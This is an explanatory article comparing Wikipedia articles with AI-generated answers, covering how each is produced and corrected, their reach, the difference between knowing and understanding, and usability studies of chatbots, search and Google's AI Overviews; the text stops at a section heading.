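# Wikipedia and AI-generated answers: how each changes access to information and understanding of it

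## What is a Wikipedia article, and what is an AI answer?

Wikipedia, the best-known collaborative encyclopedia, is a free online reference work that volunteers write and correct in public. It opened on January 15, 2001, and is hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit funded largely by donations. An AI answer is text that a large language model (LLM) writes in reply to a question. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. AI answers appear in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and at the top of search results.

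Developers train many LLMs on Wikipedia's text, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*, a collection of statistics through December 2025. Some Wikipedia editors now use LLMs when they write. Despite these links, an article and an AI answer come about in quite different ways.

### How a Wikipedia article comes about

Newcomers to Wikipedia often submit their first article to Articles for Creation, a queue in which experienced volunteers check drafts before publication. In March 2018 a user with no earlier edits submitted a draft about Donna Strickland, a physicist at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The volunteer who reviewed it, Bradv (2018), in *Strickland incident*, later explained step by step why he turned it down. (Bradv is a user name; many editors go by one.)

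According to the draft, Strickland had co-invented chirped pulse amplification, a technique for producing short, very intense laser pulses, and was a fellow of The Optical Society. Bradv thought she might well qualify for an article, but none of the draft's three references was independent of her. They were the 1985 paper she wrote with Gérard Mourou; a biography on the website of The Optical Society, which she had once led; and her staff page at Waterloo. Wikipedia's notability test requires evidence that independent sources have paid a subject significant attention. So in May he declined the draft, with a message, quoted by the South China Morning Post, that its references "do not show that the subject qualifies for a Wikipedia article". The draft's author never came back. On October 2 Strickland won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and a new article was up within 90 minutes.

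Several newspapers took the case as proof of bias against women, since Strickland's male co-laureate had had a page since 2005. Some senior editors thought Bradv had misread the rules, because a fellowship of a major scholarly society counts as grounds for an article on an academic, and the society is a reasonable source on who its fellows are. He answered that a claim of notability always needs an independent source, and that over a third of Nobel laureates since 2001 had no article when they won. He was defending himself, and that count does not compare men with women, so it leaves the charge of bias open. His account does establish that a reviewer assesses the references in a draft and is not asked to assess the physics.

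Three rules, the core content policies, govern what an article may contain:

- **Verifiability:** readers must be able to check that everything in an article comes from a reliable published source.
- **No original research:** an article may not contain facts, analysis or conclusions that no reliable source has published.
- **Neutral point of view:** an article must represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly, and roughly in proportion to their prominence.

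Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires anyone who adds or restores a statement to be able to support it with a published source, even if they are sure it is true. Quotations, and any statement that other editors have challenged or are likely to challenge, need a citation in the text itself. Anyone who doubts an unsourced sentence can mark it "citation needed" or remove it, and editors should remove contentious unsourced claims about living people immediately.

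Wikipedia's ban on original research can apply even to a sentence that combines facts from good sources. The policy gives an example about the United Nations. The organization's stated aim is to keep the peace, and there have been 160 wars since its creation. A sentence that joins these facts implies that the UN has failed, while adding "only" before "160 wars" implies that it has done well. Editors may not use either version unless a reliable source has already made the connection. They may combine sources and put them in their own words, which is a form of synthesis, but they may not add a conclusion of their own.

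A Wikipedia article can keep changing after it is published. Each time someone saves a change, the software adds a new version to a public history, which shows the time and the editor's user name or other identifier. Any editor can compare two versions and restore the older one, which editors call reverting. Every article also has a talk page where editors argue about its content, though *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) notes that only a small group of them take part. Some bots, which are automated programs, detect probable vandalism and queue it for a human editor, who can order a revert and a warning to the culprit. The same tools sometimes revert edits by well-meaning newcomers, and some of those newcomers leave.

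*Life Histories of Taboo Knowledge Artifacts* (2024) traces the history of the Wikipedia article "Menstruation", which had a more troubled start than most. Vandalism filled the page at first, until a redirect to "Menstrual cycle" replaced it. In December 2006 one editor gave menstruation its own article, and she continued to defend keeping the two articles separate. Other people tried to delete passages on evolution, including the idea that humans and apes are related. Readers used the talk page to ask for images. Over the years new editors, most of whom identified themselves as women, took over maintaining the article.

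When administrators delete an article, its text and history disappear from public view. *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia* (2013) explains that the public log keeps only basic facts about the deletion and the reason for it. An administrator deleted a 2014 attempt at an article about Strickland for copying copyrighted text, so readers today can learn that the attempt existed but cannot read it.

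### How an AI answer comes about

When someone asks a chatbot what Donna Strickland won the Nobel Prize for, the reply depends mostly on training done months earlier. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, including Wikipedia, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to reflect grammar, style and a great many facts. Facts repeated on thousands of pages affect the parameters much more than a fact from a single page, which may have almost no effect. Developers then use example answers and ratings to train the model to answer questions helpfully.

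A language model does not contain a library of stored pages, although it can reproduce some much-repeated passages word for word. It can answer from memory, using only its parameters. To write an answer, the model computes a score for every possible next token. The system turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text until it produces a marker for the end of the answer. Many current models first generate a long stretch of working in the same way, and the user sees little or none of it.

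The picking is the main reason why the same question can get different wording each time. The usual formula for the probability of token *i*, with score *s(i)*, is

*p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) ÷ Σ exp(s(j)/T)*

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Take an invented case. After the words "for her work on", the token "laser" scores 2 and "chirped" scores 1, and no other token matters. At a temperature of 1 the system picks "laser" 73% of the time and "chirped" 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88 to 12. Whichever token comes up shapes all that follows, and ten such forks with two options each already allow 1,024 different texts. Other things vary too: the earlier conversation, details that the service has stored about the user, and the model itself, which companies replace every few months.

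A model's answers to the same question can differ in wording and still state the same facts. In a sentence about Strickland, nearly all the probability after "the 2018 Nobel Prize in" should fall on "Physics", so the answers should agree. When the training text has little on a subject, the probability spreads over several candidates, some of them false. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

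A model's memory also ends where its training text ends. A model trained only on text from before October 2018 could not name Strickland's prize. An answer from memory would not meet Wikipedia's own standard either, because it comes without sources. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 16 Wikipedia editors who had used LLMs in their editing, and classified the complaint that LLMs have no sources under the theme "violates Wikipedia policies".

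A grounded answer, which the model writes from documents fetched for that question, deals with part of this problem. The system searches the web one or more times based on the question, collects passages from the pages it finds, and adds them to the model's input next to the question. Finding the passages is called retrieval, and it returns existing text unchanged. The model then writes its reply token by token as before, but the fetched passages now strongly affect which tokens are likely, and the system adds links to the pages. Merging the passages into a new text is called synthesis, and no rule like Wikipedia's stops the model from joining two sources into a conclusion that neither contains. OpenAI opened web search to all logged-in ChatGPT users in December 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported.

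Many people get grounded answers without visiting a chatbot. An AI Overview is an AI answer that Google places above its list of links, with links to a few sources. Google made AI Overviews a default feature in the United States in May 2024 (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*), and they had reached more than 100 countries by early 2025. Google also runs AI Mode, a conversational version of search. In July 2026, Google's chief executive announced that the company had combined the two into a single search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

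Wikipedia articles and grounded AI answers both link to sources, but checking those sources has different effects. A Wikipedia editor who finds that a source does not support a sentence may remove the sentence for every later reader. A grounded answer reaches its reader seconds after the model writes it, usually before anyone has compared it with the linked pages. If the reader checks the links and objects, the chatbot may give a better reply, but the correction stays in that conversation, and the next person to ask gets a newly generated answer.

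This is also why AI answers have no public revision history. A revision history records changes to a lasting page, but an AI system writes a new text for each request. The user's account may keep the conversation, and the company may keep logs, but outsiders cannot see either unless the user shares a copy.

| | Wikipedia article | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Volunteers, with some help from bots | An LLM that a company has trained |
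| When the synthesis happens | Before the reader arrives, over months or years | At the moment of asking, in seconds |
| For whom | Every reader of that language edition | The person who asked |
| Who can correct it | Almost anyone, for all later readers | The user, within one conversation; the company, for everyone, by changing the model or the system around it |
| What record remains | A public history of every version, and a talk page, unless administrators delete the article | At most a private chat and the company's logs |

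### How large each channel is

In December 2025 Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in 342 languages, by Pew Research Center's count, and about 7 million of them were in English. More than 600,000 account holders had made at least one edit in the previous 30 days. In 2024 the site received 5.7 edits a second, nearly 40% of them from bots. Between December 2015 and December 2025 people opened its pages about 508 million times a day on average, or about 185 billion times a year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give a lower estimate of more than 130 billion views a year.

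Usage figures for AI answers come from the companies that provide them. Google said that AI Overviews had passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, 2026), and Pichai put AI Mode at more than 1 billion. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users by late October (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, but this probably overstates the number of people, since OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026).

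These numbers are not directly comparable with Wikipedia's, because page views count visits and user totals count people, or at least accounts and devices. Much of what people do with a chatbot is also unlike consulting an encyclopedia. A working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, summarized by Tech Digest, analyzed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations and found that 24% of those in July 2025 sought information, up from 14% a year earlier. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), by November 2026 OpenAI estimated ChatGPT's search-like queries at about 20% of Google's volume, counting a search each time a question triggered a web lookup. AI Overviews have the widest reach, but their user total is a poor measure of how many people read them, because Google shows them to people who came for the links and may have scrolled past.

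## How does looking something up differ from having it explained?

On February 6, 1919, about 65,000 workers in Seattle began a general strike in support of the city's striking shipyard workers. It ended on February 11. Anyone can look up those dates because they are already written down, and the same sentence serves every reader equally well. Why the strike ended within a week is harder to look up. Explaining it well means choosing a few of that week's many events, connecting them to the ending, and deciding how much detail to include, which depends on who is asking. For example, a twelve-year-old needs an explanation of sympathy strikes that a student of labor history can do without.

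Retrieval returns an existing text unchanged. An explanation is an account of why or how something is so, fitted to what a particular person needs to know. Researchers who study learning through web search similarly distinguish finding a fact, which has a clear end, from searching in order to understand, which does not. *The Search as Learning Spaceship* (von Hoyer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an invented 14-year-old, Louise, who must write an essay on how thunderstorms and lightning form. Her first search gives her a video of storms set to dramatic music. She adds the word "friction", which she half remembers from a children's TV show, and gets better results. She watches two instructional videos, skips one web page, reads another because its name sounds familiar, and decides that she has enough. The search engine found these sources for her, but she has to put together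 any explanation in the essay herself.

### Who takes the last step

People can use both Wikipedia and chatbots to look up facts or get explanations. A Wikipedia article is a synthesis, and an article on a strike will usually include some explanation of why the strike ended, though one written for everybody. A chatbot may also just retrieve a fact. Asked when the Seattle strike began, it may repeat a sentence from a page that the system has just fetched.

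Someone reading a Wikipedia article still has to decide which paragraphs bear on their question and how they fit together, whereas an AI model does this before the reader sees its answer.

In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) compare LLMs with pocket calculators to describe this handover. They divide a task into inputs, a transformation and outputs. A calculator performs only the transformation, so friends who use one to split a restaurant bill must still know which numbers to add, why to divide, and what the result means. An LLM can work at all three stages. It can reframe the question, carry out the reasoning, and return text that already seems interpreted, so a student can hand over the whole task. Students can also keep much of the work by questioning and revising the text, and Voinea and colleagues think the outcome depends heavily on which they do.

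### The strike question in both channels

A reader who takes the question to Wikipedia has to go through roughly these steps:

1. Turn the question into a subject, "Seattle General Strike", because an encyclopedia has entries for subjects and not for questions.
2. Read the opening summary for the dates, the scale and the dispute behind the strike.
3. Scan the headings for a part about the ending, or read straight through.
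4. Gather the possible causes.
5. Decide which of them mattered, and how they worked together.
6. Follow a citation if something looks doubtful.

At the fourth step the reader has a fair amount to sort out. The mayor, Ole Hanson, had enlarged the police force and had federal soldiers at hand, and he threatened to use them to run essential services unless the unions called off the strike by Saturday morning, February 8. National union officers pressed their Seattle branches to go back to work. Streetcar workers and some others went back early. On Saturday the strike's executive committee recommended stopping, but the full committee of union delegates refused. On Monday the delegates agreed to end the strike the next day. The strikers' published history also mentions the strain of living in a city they had shut down. Historians add that the unions had never agreed on what would count as success.

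While looking for the answer, the reader comes across many details they did not ask for. Strikers ran kitchens that served thousands of meals a day, and unarmed war veterans from the unions patrolled the streets. Two other details bear directly on the question. The shipyard workers, whom the general strike was called to support, stayed out for weeks after everyone else went back, so the strike that ended within a week was only part of the dispute. Mayor Hanson resigned later that year and toured the country lecturing about his victory, so the popular story that he broke the strike comes partly from him and is worth checking.

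The route through a chatbot is shorter:

1. Type the question as it comes to mind. "Why did that big strike in Seattle after the First World War end so fast?" will do, with no need to know the event's name.
2. Read the reply, which will typically be a few paragraphs or a list of causes with a sentence or two on each.
3. Open the links, if the answer is grounded and the reader cares to.
4. Ask something further, or stop.

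The model selects and orders the causes. A reader may well assume that the first cause listed is the most important, even if no historian ranks it first. The answer will probably omit the kitchens and Hanson's lecture tour because the reader didn't ask about them, which helps someone in a hurry.

The fourth step has no equivalent in an article. If the reply gives the mayor's threat as the main reason the strike ended, the reader can object that his deadline passed on Saturday morning but the strike lasted until Tuesday. The chatbot can answer that objection, perhaps by distinguishing the threat from the fear of what might follow. It can also explain an unfamiliar word, go over a step more slowly, or take up a comparison, such as why the general strike in Winnipeg, Canada, a few months later lasted about six weeks. A Wikipedia article addresses an objection only if an editor foresaw it and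 had a source for the reply. The reader can ask on the talk page but may wait days for an answer, and Wikipedia's ban on original research may keep the comparison out of the article. The chatbot will offer a comparison anyway, though it may be one that no historian would accept.

But readers need some knowledge to ask follow-up questions, and an AI-generated answer may give them less of it than an article would. A reader can't object that the deadline had passed without knowing when it passed. Someone who reads an article from top to bottom comes across such details without asking for them, while a list of causes may leave them out.

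### Knowing the cause and understanding it

Suppose all a reader learns, from a decent source, is that the strike ended because national union officers pressed the local unions to return to work. That is a fair part of the truth. Does the reader now understand why the strike ended?

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from understanding why it is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example: a person can know that it is raining by opening their eyes, without knowing why. Another much-discussed example shows that even knowing the cause may not be enough for understanding. After a house burns down, a fire marshal traces the fire to faulty wiring and tells the owner, who tells his small daughter. She can now name the cause, but she cannot say how bad wiring starts a fire or what would have prevented this one. Most philosophers conclude that she does not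 understand why the house burned down, though her father does.

Philosophers disagree about what he has that she lacks. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), calls it cognitive control, meaning that a person who understands can use the explanation as well as repeat it. Stephen Grimm thinks that understanding is still a kind of knowledge, a knowledge of causes, but that it involves grasping how the effect depends on the cause and so how things would have gone if the cause had been different. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), is more interested in whole subjects. He argues that someone can know many separate facts about a subject but understands it only on seeing how those facts are connected.

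Kvanvig also argues that understanding can survive a kind of luck that destroys knowledge. He describes a reader who can correctly answer every question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America, but whose true beliefs came from a source that was right by accident. Kvanvig says this reader understands the subject but does not know it. On his view, the same might be true of someone who got a full and correct account of the strike from a model that could easily have produced a false one. Many philosophers disagree with him about luck. Philosophers also disagree about how much of an account must be true for someone to understand the subject, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes strict and more moderate positions. That question matters here because any short explanation of a strike simplifies.

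Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding why reduces to knowledge of facts. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, counts Hills among those who deny that it does, and Emily Sullivan among those who criticize their reasons. This makes little difference to someone reading about Seattle, because both sides largely agree on what a person who understands can do. In *Understanding*, Sullivan lists constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. She denies only that these abilities are practical know-how, like riding a bicycle, and holds that they are the same sort of ability that ordinary knowledge involves.

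### The feeling of understanding

People are poor judges of whether they have these abilities. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported an "illusion of explanatory depth," in which people think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

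Gaviria and Corredor found the same drop for history, which is closer to the Seattle question. They asked Colombian university students to rate their understanding of eight events in their country's recent past, such as the founding of the FARC guerrilla movement in the 1960s, and then to write a causal explanation of one. Among the 255 students in the analysis, ratings then fell by an average of 0.99 points out of 7, or 0.66 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out scores are). The drop was smaller for students who had taken courses in Colombian history.

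The illusion turns up reliably. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. It is less certain what the drop in ratings measures. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who tried to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings for speedometers and helicopters, which they hadn't tried to explain. In two of the three experiments, a comparison group only copied out a description of a room. Their ratings fell too, though less than those of people who tried to explain something (about half as much in the first of these experiments). So part of the drop comes from rating oneself twice, and part seems to be a general loss of confidence.

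Searching the web, by contrast, appears to raise people's confidence in their ability to explain things. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments. In the basic design, one group looked up explanations online and another answered the same questions without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, and the searchers rated themselves higher. Fisher and his co-authors concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge in their own heads. They did not test how well people could actually answer, so the higher ratings do not prove that the searchers were mistaken.

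Later researchers did score the answers. Pieschl (2019), in *Will using the Internet to answer knowledge questions increase users' overestimation*, tested 184 people and found that those with internet access overrated their answers more than those without it. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, repeated the test with 166 people, who had 15 minutes to answer each question, such as why cloudy nights are warmer, in their own words. Two raters scored how complete and well connected each answer was, from 0 to 7. Participants rated their confidence of giving a good answer from 1 to 7, without having seen the raters' scale. Before writing, their confidence exceeded their score by an average of 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. Afterwards the figures were 0.55 and 0.25. The differences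 between the two conditions were 0.19 SD before writing and 0.16 SD after, compared with 0.55 SD in the original study, and were statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction.

Other replications are mixed. *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, a conference poster by Bittner and Storm (2021), found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, by Eliseev and Marsh (2023), did find the effect, across four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. In the last experiment, some participants did not search but saw a list of results with short previews before they read,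 and they were as confident as the searchers. Eliseev and Marsh think the preview makes the text feel familiar when people then read it. Together, the studies support a real but probably small effect.

In an experiment by the psychologist Adrian Ward, people were more likely to mistake online information for their own knowledge if they had found it through Google than if they had followed a link to a Wikipedia page (reported in Flanagin and Lew, 2022, *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*). Ward's explanation is that a fast, seamless search feels like remembering. AI answers arrive with even less interruption, so they might make this mistake more common, but Ward's experiment used a search engine, not a chatbot.

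Flanagin and Lew also found a way to reduce the inflation. They gave 178 people 15 trivia questions. Some searched immediately, some thought for six seconds first, and some had to write down their own answer before searching. Those who wrote an answer first rated their thinking ability lower than the others did, and expected to do worse on a later quiz without a search engine. Thinking first without writing anything down made no difference on either measure. Writing down an answer presumably makes it harder for people to believe afterwards that they knew the correct one all along.

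### Does a fluent explanation give understanding?

Reading an AI-generated explanation can arguably give someone understanding. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa holds in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015) that to understand why something happened is to know why it happened. People can also pass on knowledge by telling each other things. If so, a reader who follows and believes a correct AI answer about why a strike ended understands why it ended.

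In the burning-house case, the daughter and her father both learned the cause by being told, but only he understands it. He already knew that a current can heat a wire and that a hot wire can set timber alight, and she did not. Perhaps she only needed a longer explanation, which a good chatbot can supply at whatever level she likes, continuing until she stops asking. So being told can produce understanding, provided that the listener can connect what they hear with what they already know. A fluent explanation does not guarantee that the listener will make that connection.

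Fluency is also a poor sign that the explanation is right. Voinea and colleagues warn that polished LLM text encourages people to trust fluency in place of truth, and that checking it takes more work than checking a calculator. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists a common illusion in which people who receive an explanation believe that the explainer understands the matter well and that the explanation is correct and complete. The paper also describes how Isaac Newton, asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, calculated the right answer but gave a wrong verbal reason for it. His reason would have produced wrong answers to slightly different dice problems, but nobody could have discovered this from the original problem alone, where the reason and the answer agreed.

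Hills's account supplies the kind of test that Newton's reason would have failed. She lists six things that a person who understands why something is so can do. For the Seattle question they come out as follows:

- follow someone else's explanation of why the strike ended;
- give that explanation in their own words;
- infer the result from the causes: told only that national officers were ordering the local unions back and that some had already gone, conclude that the strike would probably soon collapse;
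- do the same for a similar case, such as a general strike that the national unions support with money;
- start from the fact that the strike ended and find the right explanation for it;
- do that for a similar case too, for instance by picking out, from some facts about Winnipeg, those that explain why its strike lasted so much longer.

A clear AI answer or a clear article helps most directly with the first of these. The reader understands the subject only if they can also manage the others, at least in simple cases and without looking at the text. Partial success is common, and it is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to settle an argument at dinner may be content to know that the unions were under pressure to go back.

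Both channels can help with the rest. A reader can ask a chatbot to pose the Winnipeg question and criticize the reply, which no article will do. But the chatbot will also answer the question if asked, and then the reader's understanding hasn't been tested. Someone reading the article has to think of the test question alone, but has already had to choose among the causes to get an answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether people learn more one way or the other. With either channel, a reader can write down a guess about why the strike ended before reading anything, and afterwards see which parts had to change.

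## Which is easier to use?

A reader can get an answer to the Seattle question from either Wikipedia or an AI, but the two require different kinds of work. The standard definition of usability, from the International Organization for Standardization, has three parts: effectiveness (whether people reach their goal), efficiency (how much time and effort it takes) and satisfaction (how they feel about it). Researchers who test chatbots use the same categories. *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024) sorts earlier studies by them, with task time and mental effort under efficiency, and ease of use and pleasure under satisfaction.

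Wikipedia readers succeed if they find the right fact or the overview they wanted. They spend their effort choosing an article, scanning it and reading. Chatbot users spend theirs wording the question, reading the reply and perhaps checking it. A wrong answer from a chatbot can look as complete as a right one, so users may find it harder to tell whether they have succeeded, and they can be satisfied with an answer that is wrong.

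### What Wikipedia readers come for

*Why We Read Wikipedia* (Singer, Lemmerich et al., 2017) reports a March 2016 survey of 29,372 readers of the English edition. After correcting for who tends to answer surveys, the researchers found that 39% wanted an overview of the topic, 38% a specific fact or quick answer, and 21% an in-depth understanding. Readers could give several reasons for their visit. The most common was something they had seen in the media (30%), followed by a wish to learn (25%), a conversation (22%), boredom (20%) and work or school (16%).

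A year later, Lemmerich, Sáez-Trumper and colleagues (2018), in *Why the World Reads Wikipedia*, put the same questions to readers of 14 language editions and got more than 210,000 responses. Averaged across the editions, 35% of readers wanted a fact, 33% an overview and 32% depth. But 68% of Hindi readers wanted depth, compared with 26% of English readers and 21% of Dutch readers. Both surveys predate chatbots, and the mix may have shifted since, because a quick fact is now the easiest thing to get without opening an article.

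A correct AI answer suits someone who wants a quick fact, because they can read one sentence without scrolling. An AI answer can also suit someone who wants an overview. In the 2016 survey, 47% of readers who were new to a topic wanted an overview, compared with 32% of those who already knew it. Newcomers may prefer four plain paragraphs to a long article, but they are also the least likely to notice what those paragraphs leave out.

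AI answers serve in-depth readers less well, at least on a search page, where the typical AI Overview was only 67 words in Pew Research Center's 2025 data. A chatbot will write far more, but only if the reader keeps asking, whereas a Wikipedia article covers its whole subject under headings. Bored readers are even harder for AI to serve because they have no question to type into a chatbot. Singer and colleagues matched the survey answers to Wikipedia's server logs and found that these readers opened many pages, followed links within the site and jumped between topics.

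### Finding the passage and finding the question

The main difficulty in using an article is finding the right passage. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) randomly assigned 95 Americans to do three tasks with either a chatbot running GPT-3.5 (an early OpenAI model) or a search tool built on Google. The first task was to name the first woman in space and her age when she flew. The top search result contained the answer (Valentina Tereshkova, 26), but the page mentioned several people, and searchers often copied the wrong name. They averaged 8.19 points out of 10, while everyone with the chatbot scored 10. People with doctorates did about equally well with either tool, so the difficulty seems to affect mainly people with less practice at scanning text.

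A long Wikipedia article poses the same problem. The table of contents helps, as does the browser's find command if the reader can guess which word the article uses. A chatbot can do this searching for the reader. *Talk2X* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about a website's contents. Those who browsed the site got 69% right, and those who asked its built-in chatbot got 88%.

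With a chatbot the difficulty comes earlier, because the user starts with an empty box and has to know what to ask, while an article's headings show a newcomer what there is to know about a subject. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) measured the effect with a catalog of several thousand New York events. Local residents chose the event they would most like to attend, and some won tickets to it. One group used menus and a search box, another could only chat, and a third had both.

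The people who could only chat took 26% longer than the others and were less satisfied. They also valued their chosen event less, measured by what they would pay for it. Without a menu, they asked for the kinds of events they imagined the catalog would contain, and often it had none. After the effort of writing prompts, they tended to pick something near the top of the list. Newer models did no better than an old one. But people who already had a particular artist, venue or team in mind did as well by chat as by menu. Picking a concert is a matter of taste, so the size of these effects may not carry over to encyclopedic questions. The difficulty of asking about something you don't know exists probably does, since a reader who has never heard that national union officers intervened in Seattle won't think to ask why they did.

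The wording of a question can also change the answer. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether it was true that the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit ran from December 7 to 15, and it said yes. When they asked when the summit took place, it gave the correct dates, December 7 to 18. Current models are much stronger and probably make this error less often, but a user whose question contains a mistake still relies on the model to point it out.

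A chatbot can take over some of this work by asking the user questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compares an ordinary health chatbot with one that shows its current answer in one column and its clarifying questions in another, under the user's messages. Asking questions makes the most sense in a field like health, where people may not know which details matter.

### Speed and accuracy

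Experiments that time people with a chatbot and with an older tool have mixed results:

| Study | Task | Time with chatbot | Time without | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A fact, a list of websites, a fact-check | 11 minutes | 19 minutes | Chatbot more satisfying |
| *Talk2X* | Questions about a website | 13 minutes | 21 minutes | Chatbot more usable |
| Allu and Kagan | Choosing an event | 26% longer | | Chat alone less satisfying |
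| Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?* | Reading up on a debated topic | 8 minutes | 5.5 minutes | No difference |

In the last of these, 194 people researched a question such as whether bottled water should be banned, using either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini. The chatbot users spent longer, possibly because they had long replies to read, yet the two groups rated their tools about equally efficient. Chatbots seem to save the most time when the question has a definite answer and the user knows what to ask. None of these experiments compared a chatbot with Wikipedia, although search engines often lead there.

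Saving time with a chatbot can mean checking less. Over all three of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the two groups scored about the same, 8.55 for the chatbot and 8.77 for search. On the third task, fact-checking three statements from a news article, the chatbot users scored 5.83 and the searchers 8.37. One of the statements gave the wrong dates for the Copenhagen summit, and 70.8% of the chatbot users marked it true. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, which made errors that current models would not, so the gap in scores is out of date. But people may still take a chatbot's first answer and stop, as these users mostly did.

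*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes the same pattern in a larger randomized experiment on consumer decisions. People using an LLM-based search tool finished sooner, with fewer but more complex queries, and enjoyed the search more. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using ordinary search when the tool's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a follow-up, highlighting parts of the answer according to the model's confidence helped users catch far more of the errors and left most other measures unchanged.

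*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an estimate that almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking chats contain a claim worth checking, so checking everything is hardly an option. People seem to look at sources less when an AI system has already answered. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) mentions a study in which 21 expert users opened far fewer sources with an AI answer engine than with a traditional search engine.

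### Google with and without AI Overviews

Most people see AI answers on a search page. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on the browsing of 900 American adults who let the center track it in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the overview on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

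Google disputed the study's methods and its choice of searches. The comparison is difficult because searches that trigger an overview differ from those that don't. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced one, against 53% of those with ten words or more, and people who type a long question may behave differently from people who type "weather". Pew's researchers later accounted for query length, question words and each person's own habits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the differences remained, but the researchers still decline to call them effects of the overviews. They had also rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so some people may have seen a different page from the one the researchers got.

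Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each person installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026 and was randomly assigned to one of three versions. The first only recorded browsing (396 people), the second deleted every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap (374), and the third sent every search to AI Mode (295). In the first two groups, over 95% of people either noticed no change or weren't sure.

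Google generated an overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.37 clicks on unpaid results, against 0.62 for people whose browser extension hid it, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The researchers put the drop at 39.8%. The share of searches that ended without any such click rose from 54% to 73%, a relative increase of 34.5%. These figures come from the paper's June revision; the April draft put the two changes at 38% and 33%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

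The effect appeared only when the overview was at the top of the page, as it usually was, and it was clear for searches that sought information. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches people made did not change. Google has argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the pages they opened or how often they left immediately. Wikipedia was among the three sites that overviews linked to most in Pew's data, so some of the lost visits would probably have gone to Wikipedia.

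At the end of the two weeks, the participants rated Google from 1 to 5. Overall satisfaction averaged 4.0 both with and without overviews, and ratings for the quality of information and ease of finding it did not differ either. Satisfaction in the AI Mode group averaged 2.9, and many people in that group had left the study or installed other extensions to get the ordinary page back. Their extension sent them to a chat interface even when they only wanted to reach a particular website, so the low rating may reflect being forced to use the interface as much as dislike of AI answers.

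### Why convenience and satisfaction can part

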